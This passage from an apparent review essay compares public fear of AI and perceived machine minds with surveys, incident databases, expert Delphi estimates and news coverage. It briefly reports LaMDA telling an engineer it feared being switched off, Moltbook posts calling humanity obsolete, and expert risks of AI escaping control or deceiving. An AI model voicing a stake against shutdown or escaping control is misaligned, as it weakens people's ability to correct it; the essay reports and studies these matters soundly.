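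Again, people who saw more mind overall felt less threatened. But four of the 14 capacities were understanding human values, upholding them, keeping to goals that are safe for humans, and being friendly. Anyone who credits a chatbot with all four has already called it fairly safe, so part of the negative correlation is built into the scale. The correlation between self-direction and threat would matter most here, but Pauketat and colleagues did not report it and left the subject to future research. They published their data, so another researcher could calculate it.

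These results conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who showed students photographs of particular robots. The more mind the students saw in the mechanical robots, the more damage they expected from them. People may find a mind frightening in a particular machine and still think well of AI in general.

### Too little mind for the job

How people react to a machine that seems to have a mind may also depend on what the machine is for. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proposed that people fear an AI in a job when it seems to lack the traits the job requires. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each of the 20 countries, with samples representative of each country by age and gender.

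Participants first rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then watched a one-minute video about AI, with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars, and rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each job. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

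For each person and job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential was at least as high as the job's requirement. The table shows this count for care workers, using one imaginary person's ratings.

| Trait | Needed by a care worker | Possible for AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 95 | 40 | No |
| Sincere | 90 | 45 | No |
| Tolerant | 90 | 60 | No |
| Fair | 80 | 65 | No |
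| Competent | 85 | 90 | Yes |
| Determined | 70 | 75 | Yes |
| Intelligent | 70 | 95 | Yes |
| Imaginative | 50 | 55 | Yes |

AI matches the requirements for a care worker on four of the eight traits. If the same person thought a journalist needed only 40 points of warmth and 60 of tolerance, and the same as a care worker on the other six traits, AI would match on six. The model would predict less fear of the AI journalist than of the AI care worker, although the person's opinion of AI is the same in both cases.

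On this account, an AI care worker is frightening because it seems to have too little mind. People would fear it less if they thought it could be warm and sincere, but warmth might not make an AI accountant any less frightening. The effect of perceived mind on fear, b, would then depend on the job and be negative for jobs that people think require feelings.

Missing traits can also be a sign of hazard. An AI care worker that doesn't notice a patient's distress may leave the patient in pain, and an AI judge that isn't fair may imprison innocent people. Someone who fears these machines may simply expect them to do the job badly and have no particular feelings about minds.

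### How well the model predicts fear

More matches went with less fear, but the relationship was tiny for individuals. Each extra match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, so the predicted difference between no matches and all eight is only about eight points. The number of matches explained 0.4% of the variation in individual answers.

The model explained 40% of the variation in fear when Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each job in each country. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, as it does in studies of dread. Part of the 40% also reflects that some jobs cause more fear than others everywhere. When the researchers allowed for these differences between jobs, the figure fell to about 15%. The job requirements alone, without any information about AI, explained almost 29%. Much of the model's success may therefore come from a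 simpler pattern, in which people are more afraid of AI in jobs where they expect a lot of the human.

The researchers also asked about AI's potential only once, for AI in general, so each person's rating is the same for every job. When someone fears an AI judge more than an AI journalist, the difference must therefore come from the jobs, not from how much mind the person sees in each AI. The study gives good evidence that fear depends on the role, but it does not show that an AI with more warmth would frighten people less.

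By itself, people's rating of AI's potential had no significant relationship with fear, either among individuals or across countries. This is evidence against the idea that perceiving more mind in AI generally reduces fear. When Dong and colleagues held both the requirements and the number of matches fixed, people who saw more potential in AI were slightly more afraid. This could mean that they find a humanlike machine threatening once it is good enough for the job. But the number of matches depends partly on AI's potential, so it is hard to interpret the effect of one while holding the other fixed.

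AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17. The model substantially underestimated fear of AI judges, so missing traits do not fully explain that fear. Hazard could be part of the explanation, since a judge can send someone to prison and a journalist cannot. But participants did not rate how much damage a bad judge or journalist could do, so the study cannot separate the stakes of a job from the traits it requires. Dong and colleagues also did not control for worries about unemployment, privacy or discrimination.

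### Differences between countries

Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. To test whether chance could explain these differences, Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. Fear varied far more among the real countries than among the artificial ones. Some of the variation may arise because people in some countries choose high numbers on rating scales more readily than people in others.

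Countries also differed greatly in the traits people thought AI could have, but a country's average rating of AI's potential did not help predict its level of fear. Neither did its wealth, religiosity, individualism or investment in AI, for any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed moderate relationships.

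Japan's low fear may not come from comfort with machines that have minds, although Japanese participants in Takahashi and colleagues' survey attributed more agency to robots than to adult humans. Japan, China and Turkey were the three countries where more matches did not go with less fear. Dong and colleagues declined to speculate about why, since a few exceptions among 20 countries are to be expected.

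### Anthropomorphism, familiarity and loneliness

In the AIMS data, people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphize technology felt slightly less threatened, although people who see human qualities in almost anything might be expected to fear AI more. The scale asks only about robots, computers, AI and digital simulations. A question about whether computers have minds of their own is so close to the questions on perceived mind that it hardly measures a separate trait. Asking whether people see intentions in the weather or in a car would be a better test.

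AIMS measured exposure to AI, meaning how often people use it or read and watch things about it, not what they know about it. People with more exposure saw considerably more mind in AI (a correlation of 0.40) and felt slightly less threatened by it (−0.08). Exposure could therefore make seeing a mind in AI look reassuring, but it accounts for only 0.40 × −0.08 = −0.03 of the −0.15 correlation between perceived mind and threat. Politics accounts for even less, at −0.05 × 0.17 = −0.01.

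In a comparison of two samples from 2024, however, the group that saw less mind in AI also felt less threatened. Besides their usual sample, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, the website that supplied participants for many of the experiments. The Prolific participants were better educated, and 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. They saw less mind in AI (40.6 against 45.6), were less likely to think that sentient AI existed (11% against 17%) and felt less threatened (4.47 against 4.72).

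The Prolific sample saw less mind in AI and also felt less threatened by it, although in the earlier waves people who saw less mind felt more threatened. Differences in exposure cannot explain why the Prolific participants saw less mind, because people with more exposure usually see more. Reading and watching stories about AI may make it seem more like a mind, while technical knowledge may make it seem less like one. A short quiz on how language models work would help distinguish these two effects.

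Loneliness could also affect both perceived mind and fear. Epley and colleagues proposed that people who want company see more mind in machines. If so, lonely people may see more mind in AI and fear it less, which would fit the AIMS data, where more perceived mind goes with less fear. But neither the AIMS questionnaires of 2021 and 2023 nor Dong and colleagues measured loneliness.

### Direction, shared causes and question order

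The negative correlation between perceived mind and threat could mean that seeing a mind in AI reassures people, but fear could also affect whether they see one. Someone who feels threatened by AI may insist that it is only a machine, just as Xu and colleagues' participants decided that agency was less essential to being human after reading that robots had it. Pauketat and colleagues accept that the influence could run in either direction. Interviewing the same people several times would show whether perceived mind changes before or after fear does.

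A shared cause could also produce the correlation. Suppose enthusiasm for technology correlates 0.5 with perceived mind and −0.3 with threat, and neither perceived mind nor threat affects the other. The two would still have a correlation of 0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15, the same as in the AIMS data.

Science fiction is the most familiar candidate for a shared cause, since it often shows machines that are both conscious and murderous. If it made people see more mind and more danger in AI, it would push the correlation upwards. That could hide a stronger negative relationship, but it could not explain the negative relationship that the researchers found. The same applies to some people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, which would raise their scores on both mind and threat.

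In the 2023 survey on AI safety, people who agreed that "Reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI, but agreement was linked more strongly to trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Science fiction fans were more likely to support protections for sentient AI. These results give little sign that science fiction mainly frightens people, though people who already like AI may choose to watch more films about it.

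Question order matters because a person who has just considered whether AI has feelings may answer differently when asked whether it is dangerous. In the first two AIMS waves, the mind and threat questions were in separate sections, and the researchers randomly varied which came first. Comparing the two halves of the sample would show whether thinking about minds changes the threat ratings. But even participants who saw the threat section first knew the survey was about AI, and many of its other questions were about whether sentient machines deserve respect or protection from torture. Such questions may encourage people who see a mind in AI to think of it as vulnerable.

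Dong and colleagues asked all participants to rate first the traits each job needs, then the traits AI could have, and finally their fear. So participants had just rated both care workers and AI on warmth when they rated their fear of an AI care worker. This probably made any mismatch between the two more noticeable than it would be in daily life, but the relationship between mismatch and individual fear was still tiny.

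## What people worry about, compared with measures of hazard

The surveys of perceived mind and fear compared people with one another. To find out whether fear follows hazard, researchers also need to know how dangerous AI systems are. Nobody can measure that danger well, but researchers can estimate it by counting reported harm, testing what AI can do, or asking experts.

### Records of reported harm

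The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts more than 1,400 such incidents by type of risk, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

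A harm gets into these records only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and publishes an account. Suppose journalists report 1 in 10 of the harms that chatbots cause, but only 1 in 1,000 of the payments that welfare programs wrongly stop. If chatbots cause 200 harms and the programs wrongly stop 10,000 payments, the database will contain 20 chatbot incidents and 10 welfare incidents. Chatbots will look twice as harmful, although the welfare programs caused 50 times as many harms. The database's editors might also treat all 10 welfare reports as a single incident.

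Undercounting is a particular problem here because journalists may prefer stories about machines that seem to have minds. Suppose fear = a + b(mind) + c(hazard), where b is 0.3 and c is 0.5, and each unit of perceived mind adds 0.4 units to a system's recorded hazard without making the system more dangerous. A researcher who relies on the records will then estimate b as 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Because the records exaggerate the harm done by systems that seem to have minds, fear of those systems would seem roughly in proportion to the harm they do.

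Incident records also omit dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A database of nuclear accidents would have been almost empty in the early years of nuclear power, but that would not have shown that reactors were safe.

### Tests of what AI can do

Capability tests can reveal a danger before it causes harm. For example, testers can build a simulated company network and see whether an AI breaks into it without human help.

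A test can be easier than a real attack because testers may switch off the AI's safeguards and leave the network undefended. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards and escape the company's notice. Success in such a test shows what an AI could do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

How dangerous an AI is does not depend on what people think of its mind. If an AI can break into company networks, someone who considers it a mindless program has as much reason to worry about their employer's network as someone who thinks it has feelings. But testers choose which dangers to test for, and tend to choose severe ones. A test of cyberattacks, for example, doesn't measure how often a welfare program makes mistakes.

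### Experts' estimates

Experts can estimate harms that are missing from incident records and difficult to test. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected such estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

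The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. If companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These are the five they considered most severe:

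| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, persuasion and designing weapons, whether people misuse them or the AI itself uses them to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or countries racing each other may release unsafe systems. Only the first of the five risks has much to do with an AI's own agency, and none requires an AI that can feel.

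Average severity differs from hazard as researchers in this field usually define it, because the steps on the severity scale are very unequal. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million and level 5 more than a million. Suppose experts give one risk a 10% chance of reaching level 2, 40% of level 3, 40% of level 4 and 10% of level 5, and give another risk chances of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for levels 1 to 5. Both risks have an average severity of 3.5. But if level 3 means 50 deaths, level 4 means 10,000 and level 5 means a million, the first risk has about 104,000 expected deaths and the second about 303,000. This may be why false information ranks so high on average severity, although its chance of causing a catastrophe is well below those of the other four.

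Combining the 18 estimates into one would be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against this kind of calculation because the categories overlap. For example, a single cyberattack using AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

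The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each expert rated the risks in their own specialty. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These figures conflict less with the experts' estimates than they seem to, because the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

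The experts' worries did not always match their own severity ratings. Each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most from all 24, including those outside their expertise. Overreliance on AI, which included anthropomorphizing AI and becoming emotionally dependent on it, ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people who don't specialize in them, or that the scale did not measure something the experts cared about.

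The study also covered the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. Experts rated this risk low, but the severity scale included only harm to people, institutions, property and the environment, and they struggled to apply it to a machine's suffering. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main comparisons, so the low rating does not show that experts dismiss it.

### What polls can show

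Pollsters often ask people about dangers they might not have thought of themselves. In 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. Someone who had never considered this could reasonably say they were somewhat concerned, as they might about an asteroid. They could also be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, rather than of a conscious machine.

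Extinction does not seem to be most people's main worry about AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss, in which Americans tended to worry more about concrete problems such as losing jobs, which an AI can take without seeming to think or feel.

Answers to open questions are closer to what people have on their minds, so they are better evidence for the attention version of the claim, that perceived mind determines which hazards people notice first. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) in which about half of the participants could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Robots may come to mind because they look as if they have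 minds, but also because they are easier to picture than software. The study also predates ChatGPT, so people might now think of a chatbot first.

### Where researchers and the public agree

Polls of the public alone cannot show whether people worry about the wrong things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in June and July 2024. They reused some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public to compare the two groups' answers.

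The public and the researchers chose from a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. None of these requires an AI with a mind. People can spread lies with a program they don't consider conscious. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

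The agreement is evidence against the idea that the public is preoccupied with thinking machines while experts worry about real harm. It is not conclusive, because choosing from a list can make people's worries look more alike than they are. Someone whose first thought about AI is the *Terminator* films may still tick "cybercrime". The researchers and the public also answered in different years. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between British researchers and other researchers on any major issue.

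The groups disagreed much more about AI's benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. Someone who sees little to gain from AI may view it more negatively without believing it is more dangerous.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues that supports this. In that survey, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention a Pew Research Center survey in which experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

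### Ratings of 71 scenarios

*Perception Gaps*, by Brauner and colleagues, is a broader comparison that allows a closer look at machines with minds. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do or be like in 10 years. They rated each scenario on qualities including how likely it was and how risky it would be for them personally. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

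On average, the public rated the scenarios' risk at 35 and the experts rated it at 19. The public saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (68), AI supervising people's private lives (67) and AI determining warfare (66). An AI with its own consciousness ranked 12th, at 51. People saw more risk in an AI that makes decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal (58), which is more like the welfare program than like a lonely chatbot.

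This counts against the strong version of the claim, in which only perceived mind matters, but does not rule out the moderate version. The public thought AI was much more likely to make hiring decisions than to become conscious, and their risk ratings seem to partly reflect such beliefs. They rated the risk of "destroys humanity" at only 42, which would make little sense if they had ignored how unlikely they thought it was.

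Experts and the public differed by 24 points on consciousness. They differed much more on some topics that have little to do with minds. The public rated the risk of AI flying passenger planes at 37 and the experts at −13, a difference of 50 points. For self-driving cars, the difference was 47 points.

The table below groups some of the scenarios to check whether this pattern is general. The first group has six scenarios about an AI's inner life or character: it is conscious, understands emotions, has a sense of responsibility, acts morally, is humorous or considers humans a threat. The second has six in which AI does a practical job: flying planes, driving cars, choosing medical treatments, diagnosing illness, teaching or controlling food production. The third has four in which AI escapes human control, makes independent decisions that affect people's lives, recreates itself or optimizes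 itself.

| Scenarios | Public's risk rating | Experts' risk rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner life and character (6) | 28 | 1 | 27 |
| Practical jobs (6) | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Acting without human control (4) | 51 | 46 | 5 |
| All 71 | 35 | 19 | 15 |

The public was more worried than the experts about AI having an inner life, but the gap was just as large for AI doing practical jobs. A general difference in trust could explain both gaps. The public also did not find the inner-life scenarios especially risky. Their average rating for these scenarios was 28, which is below the average for all scenarios, although it rises to 38 without the humorous AI, which almost nobody minded.

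The public worried much more about AI acting without human control, and the experts' ratings were close to theirs. In the Corion experiments too, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm more reliably than describing it as sentient. The experts' ratings suggest that the public has some reason to be wary of autonomy.

These averages are rough. Brauner and colleagues did not group the scenarios this way, and a different selection could change the results. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 63 points, which gives a margin of error of around ±25 for one scenario. The 24-point gap for consciousness could therefore be due to chance, but the 50-point gap for planes is too large to be explained that way.

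People's general attitude to AI probably influenced their ratings as well. Members of the public who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful (correlation −0.64). The link was weaker among the experts (−0.30), who seem to have judged risks and benefits more separately. If many people simply like or dislike AI, they may rate AI consciousness and AI piloting similarly.

### Eight risks compared

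The next table matches eight of the German scenarios with the closest risks in the Delphi study, in order of public concern. The match is often loose, since an AI that writes the news, for example, need not write false news. The last column estimates how easily each harm gets into an incident database. A simple count of incidents would be misleading because it could give a single fake photograph the same weight as a fraud with thousands of victims.

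| Risk | Public's rating | AI experts' rating | Delphi panel: severity rank out of 24, and chance of catastrophe | Likely to appear in incident records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 78 | Joint 1st, 21% (weapons and cyberattacks) | Yes, if victims notice |
| AI knows everything about a person | 61 | 74 | Below 5th (loss of privacy) | Only if someone discovers it |
| Humans lose control of AI | 57 | 44 | Below 5th, about 17% (AI pursuing its own goals) | Mostly as near misses |
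| AI is conscious | 51 | 27 | No equivalent | No |
| AI writes the news | 50 | 70 | 5th, 13% (false information) | Yes |
| AI destroys many jobs | 49 | 46 | Below 5th, at least 11% (inequality and unemployment) | Rarely |
| An elite influences AI | 45 | 57 | 4th, 18% (power centralization) | Rarely |
| AI makes people lonely | 40 | 18 | 20th (overreliance) | Rarely |

Perceived mind could explain why the public is more concerned than the experts about conscious AI. People may find a conscious machine alarming in itself, or they may assume it would have goals of its own. But the public also gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of becoming conscious within 10 years, and that alone could explain the gap.

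Perceived mind could also contribute to fear of losing control, since people who think an AI has its own goals may expect it to resist human control. However, there is little excess fear to explain. The public's rating was only 13 points above the experts', and the Delphi panel estimated about a 17% chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals. The panel gave a lower figure for false information, even though false information has a higher average severity.

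Loneliness is a different case because perceived mind may be one of its causes. A chatbot that seems to have a mind may encourage people to spend time with it instead of with friends. Someone can worry about this without finding the chatbot frightening or believing that it has a mind.

Perceived mind does not explain why criminal misuse and loss of privacy worry the public most. Many of these cases involve people with bad intentions, and Ames and Fiske found that intended harm seems worse to people than accidental harm. But the intention is the criminal's or the company's, not the AI's. The experts rated both risks even higher than the public did, so the public doesn't seem to be overreacting.

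Job losses show why a single measure of hazard is not enough. The public and the experts rated them almost the same, but an incident database can easily miss them because there is no single event to report when a company hires fewer people. A researcher who compared worry only with incidents might conclude that people have no good reason to worry about their jobs.

The original suspicion was also that people overlook machines that quietly do damage. A scenario outside the table, AI that "prefers certain groups of people", fits this well because such a system could turn down thousands of applicants without ever seeming to think or feel. The public rated its risk at 38, while the experts rated it at 62. This was the largest gap among the scenarios in which the experts saw more risk than the public did.

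But the public also thought this scenario was much less likely than the experts did, so they may not have heard about biased software. And because the question was about personal risk, people who expect an AI to prefer their own group may not feel threatened. The public did worry about other decision-making software. They rated AI that decides who gets a loan at 42, compared with the experts' 29, and were about as worried as the experts about AI that makes hiring decisions. Lack of information about particular harms fits these results better than indifference to machines without minds.

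### Why the experts seem to disagree

Experts give different impressions of whether the public is too afraid of an AI catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it. The Delphi panel, however, judged that most of the 24 risks it considered had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

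The two groups' answers could be compatible, because the questions were so different. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The "What one thing" question allowed only one main worry, while the Delphi experts considered each risk separately. The Delphi study also counted catastrophes that did not threaten human survival, such as a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody. Few people would call that an existential risk.

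The way O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers also makes the 3.4% for existential risk look smaller than it is. They used about 50 categories and put each answer in up to three, so the average category contained only about 2.7% of answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) had separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4% of answers, about as much as malicious use. This is still a minority, and some of these answers were about ordinary software that makes important decisions badly.

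The Delphi experts, who study AI risk, also gave scattered answers. When each named three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, made up 26.8% of answers, and dangerous capabilities made up 21.6%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

The two groups also consisted of different kinds of people. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed researchers who had recently published AI papers, including some who develop computer vision and some who apply AI in other sciences. Of those who completed the survey, 77% worked in universities or research organizations. Nearly all of the Delphi experts had spent at least two years working on AI risk. Neither group is a neutral standard. The Delphi experts had probably thought more about catastrophes, but people who expect catastrophes are also more likely to take jobs in AI risk. The surveyed researchers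 may have had less reason to exaggerate the danger, but more reason to think well of their own field.

In the researchers' survey, 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) was inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Disagreement about how capable AI will become can therefore look like disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

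Finally, the surveys took place more than a year apart, and AI advanced quickly in between. O'Donovan and colleagues finished their survey in July 2024, before AI could do much work on its own. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025. A researcher who thought in 2024 that AI was too weak to cause a catastrophe may have been right about the models of the time and may have since changed their mind.

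Asking the same people both questions would show how much of the disagreement is real. If most of those who named misinformation as their main worry also gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the two surveys would not conflict. If they put the chance near zero, AI researchers and risk specialists would disagree about the hazard itself, and anyone judging whether the public was too afraid would first have to decide which group to believe.

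## What draws news coverage and political attention

News coverage, laws and votes are better evidence than most surveys on whether perceived mind determines which hazards people notice first, because editors, legislators and campaigners choose their own topics instead of responding to a researcher's list.

### How an event gains attention

Some events attract far more attention than their direct harm would suggest. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain why. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

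In the first stage of the process, information about an event passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each can strengthen or weaken the message, or add and remove parts. People tend to become more alarmed when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, and when it is dramatic or brings to mind powerful images such as mushroom clouds.

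In the second stage, people and institutions interpret the information and react to it, sometimes in ways that harm others who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25%, regardless of who made it.

An event also attracts more attention if it seems to be a sign of worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues call this its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor can alarm a whole country if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. The process can also reduce attention to a danger. Kasperson and colleagues noted that the public took little interest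 in well-documented dangers such as indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

A chatbot that describes a fear of being switched off has most of the qualities that attract attention. The story is dramatic, experts argue about it, it recalls science fiction films, and it may seem like a sign of what AI will become. A welfare program's errors have few of these qualities, and they build up gradually, so there may be no particular day to report them. The chatbot could therefore receive more coverage even if perceived mind had no effect of its own.

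Critics have complained that the framework leaves "amplification" unclear. An amplified risk could be "louder or riskier", in the words of an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organization: the coverage may be out of proportion to the danger, or the danger itself may have grown. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk separate from society's response to it. But Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still introduces the framework with events that technical experts consider relatively minor. Anyone who uses the framework to show that the public overreacts needs a separate measure of hazard.

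### Three AIs that seemed to have minds

In June 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The story was about LaMDA's possible sentience, not any damage it had done. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), LaMDA had told Lemoine over months of conversations that it feared being turned off and felt happy or sad at times. Google put Lemoine on leave and later fired him, and scientists rejected his claim.

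*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) criticizes wording in the *Post*'s article, such as a sentence in which Lemoine says LaMDA had been telling the reporter what she wanted to hear. This implies that LaMDA had worked out what she was thinking. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the newspaper could have strengthened the impression that LaMDA had a mind while passing on the story, although Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that wording alone has little effect on readers' fears.

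In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to be alive. Microsoft soon limited the length of the chatbot's conversations.

The closest figures on coverage of LaMDA and Sydney come from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They analyzed 5,846 articles about AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. Journalists also changed which human qualities they attributed to AI.

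The LaMDA story broke near the start of those twelve months, and the first half had about a tenth as much coverage as the second. A claim that an AI was sentient evidently drew much less attention to AI than a product anyone could try. Sydney appeared in the second half and may have added to the increase, but it can't explain most of it, since ChatGPT was already famous. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reviews earlier research that also found that coverage jumps when there is a major technical breakthrough or a policy debate. The comparison between LaMDA and ChatGPT is rough, because ChatGPT probably seemed more like a mind to its users than earlier software did.

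The LaMDA and Sydney stories don't seem to have convinced many people that AI is sentient. In the AIMS surveys, the share of Americans who thought sentient AI existed hardly changed between late 2021, before both stories, and spring 2023, after them. People can read about a supposedly conscious machine because the story is strange, without believing the machine is conscious.

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) describes agents debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. News outlets around the world covered the story. Huamani (2026) wrote an Associated Press article headlined *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, and the rest of the headline contained the claim that the agents were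 plotting to overthrow humans.

Li found that humans were behind most of the dramatic posts. The software woke each agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting by itself should have posted at fairly regular intervals. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 15% posted regularly enough to seem autonomous, and 55% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral topics to the first agents that posted about them, and none of them was clearly autonomous. This doesn't count against the claim, which is about whether people perceive minds in the agents, not whether the agents have them.

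YouScan, a social media monitoring company, counted 163,280 mentions of Moltbook in the United States, over six times as many as in any other country. Without similar counts for other AI stories, the figure does not show that Moltbook received unusual attention.

Moltbook's operators also left its database unsecured, so anyone who found it could post as any agent. This problem did not depend on whether the agents seemed to have minds. A researcher could compare how many articles covered the security failure with how many covered the agents' supposed consciousness. Both stories concerned the same site in the same weeks, so the comparison would avoid many of the differences between separate events. YouScan reports that people in Britain and Canada focused more on security than on philosophical debates, which suggests that the balance may vary by country.

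Polls taken soon afterwards found Americans worried about more practical matters. In mid-February 2026, most respondents to an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) said that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 58% said they had little or no trust in AI. In March, 7 in 10 respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected the same job losses. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI, including its effect on jobs and its use by businesses, had become less positive after improving for two years. Moltbook may have contributed to this change, but these answers are not evidence that it did.

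### Harm from systems without a perceived mind

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a real case similar to the hypothetical welfare program. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help choose which parents to investigate, wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud, and made many repay large sums. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the scandal. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

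None of the LaMDA, Sydney and Moltbook episodes brought down a government, but the scandal differed from them in many ways besides perceived mind. It had thousands of victims, while the LaMDA story had none, and voters could blame ministers and officials for it. The scandal shows that a system nobody credits with a mind can attract enormous political attention when the harm is serious enough, but not how much attention the same harm would have attracted if the program had seemed to have feelings.

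The scandal is also famous because people eventually noticed it, and other faulty programs may have escaped attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six steps before a harm appears in a public incident database, from detecting it to checking that it fits the database's definitions. They write that such a database is likely to include an American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral, but to miss a credit-scoring program that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

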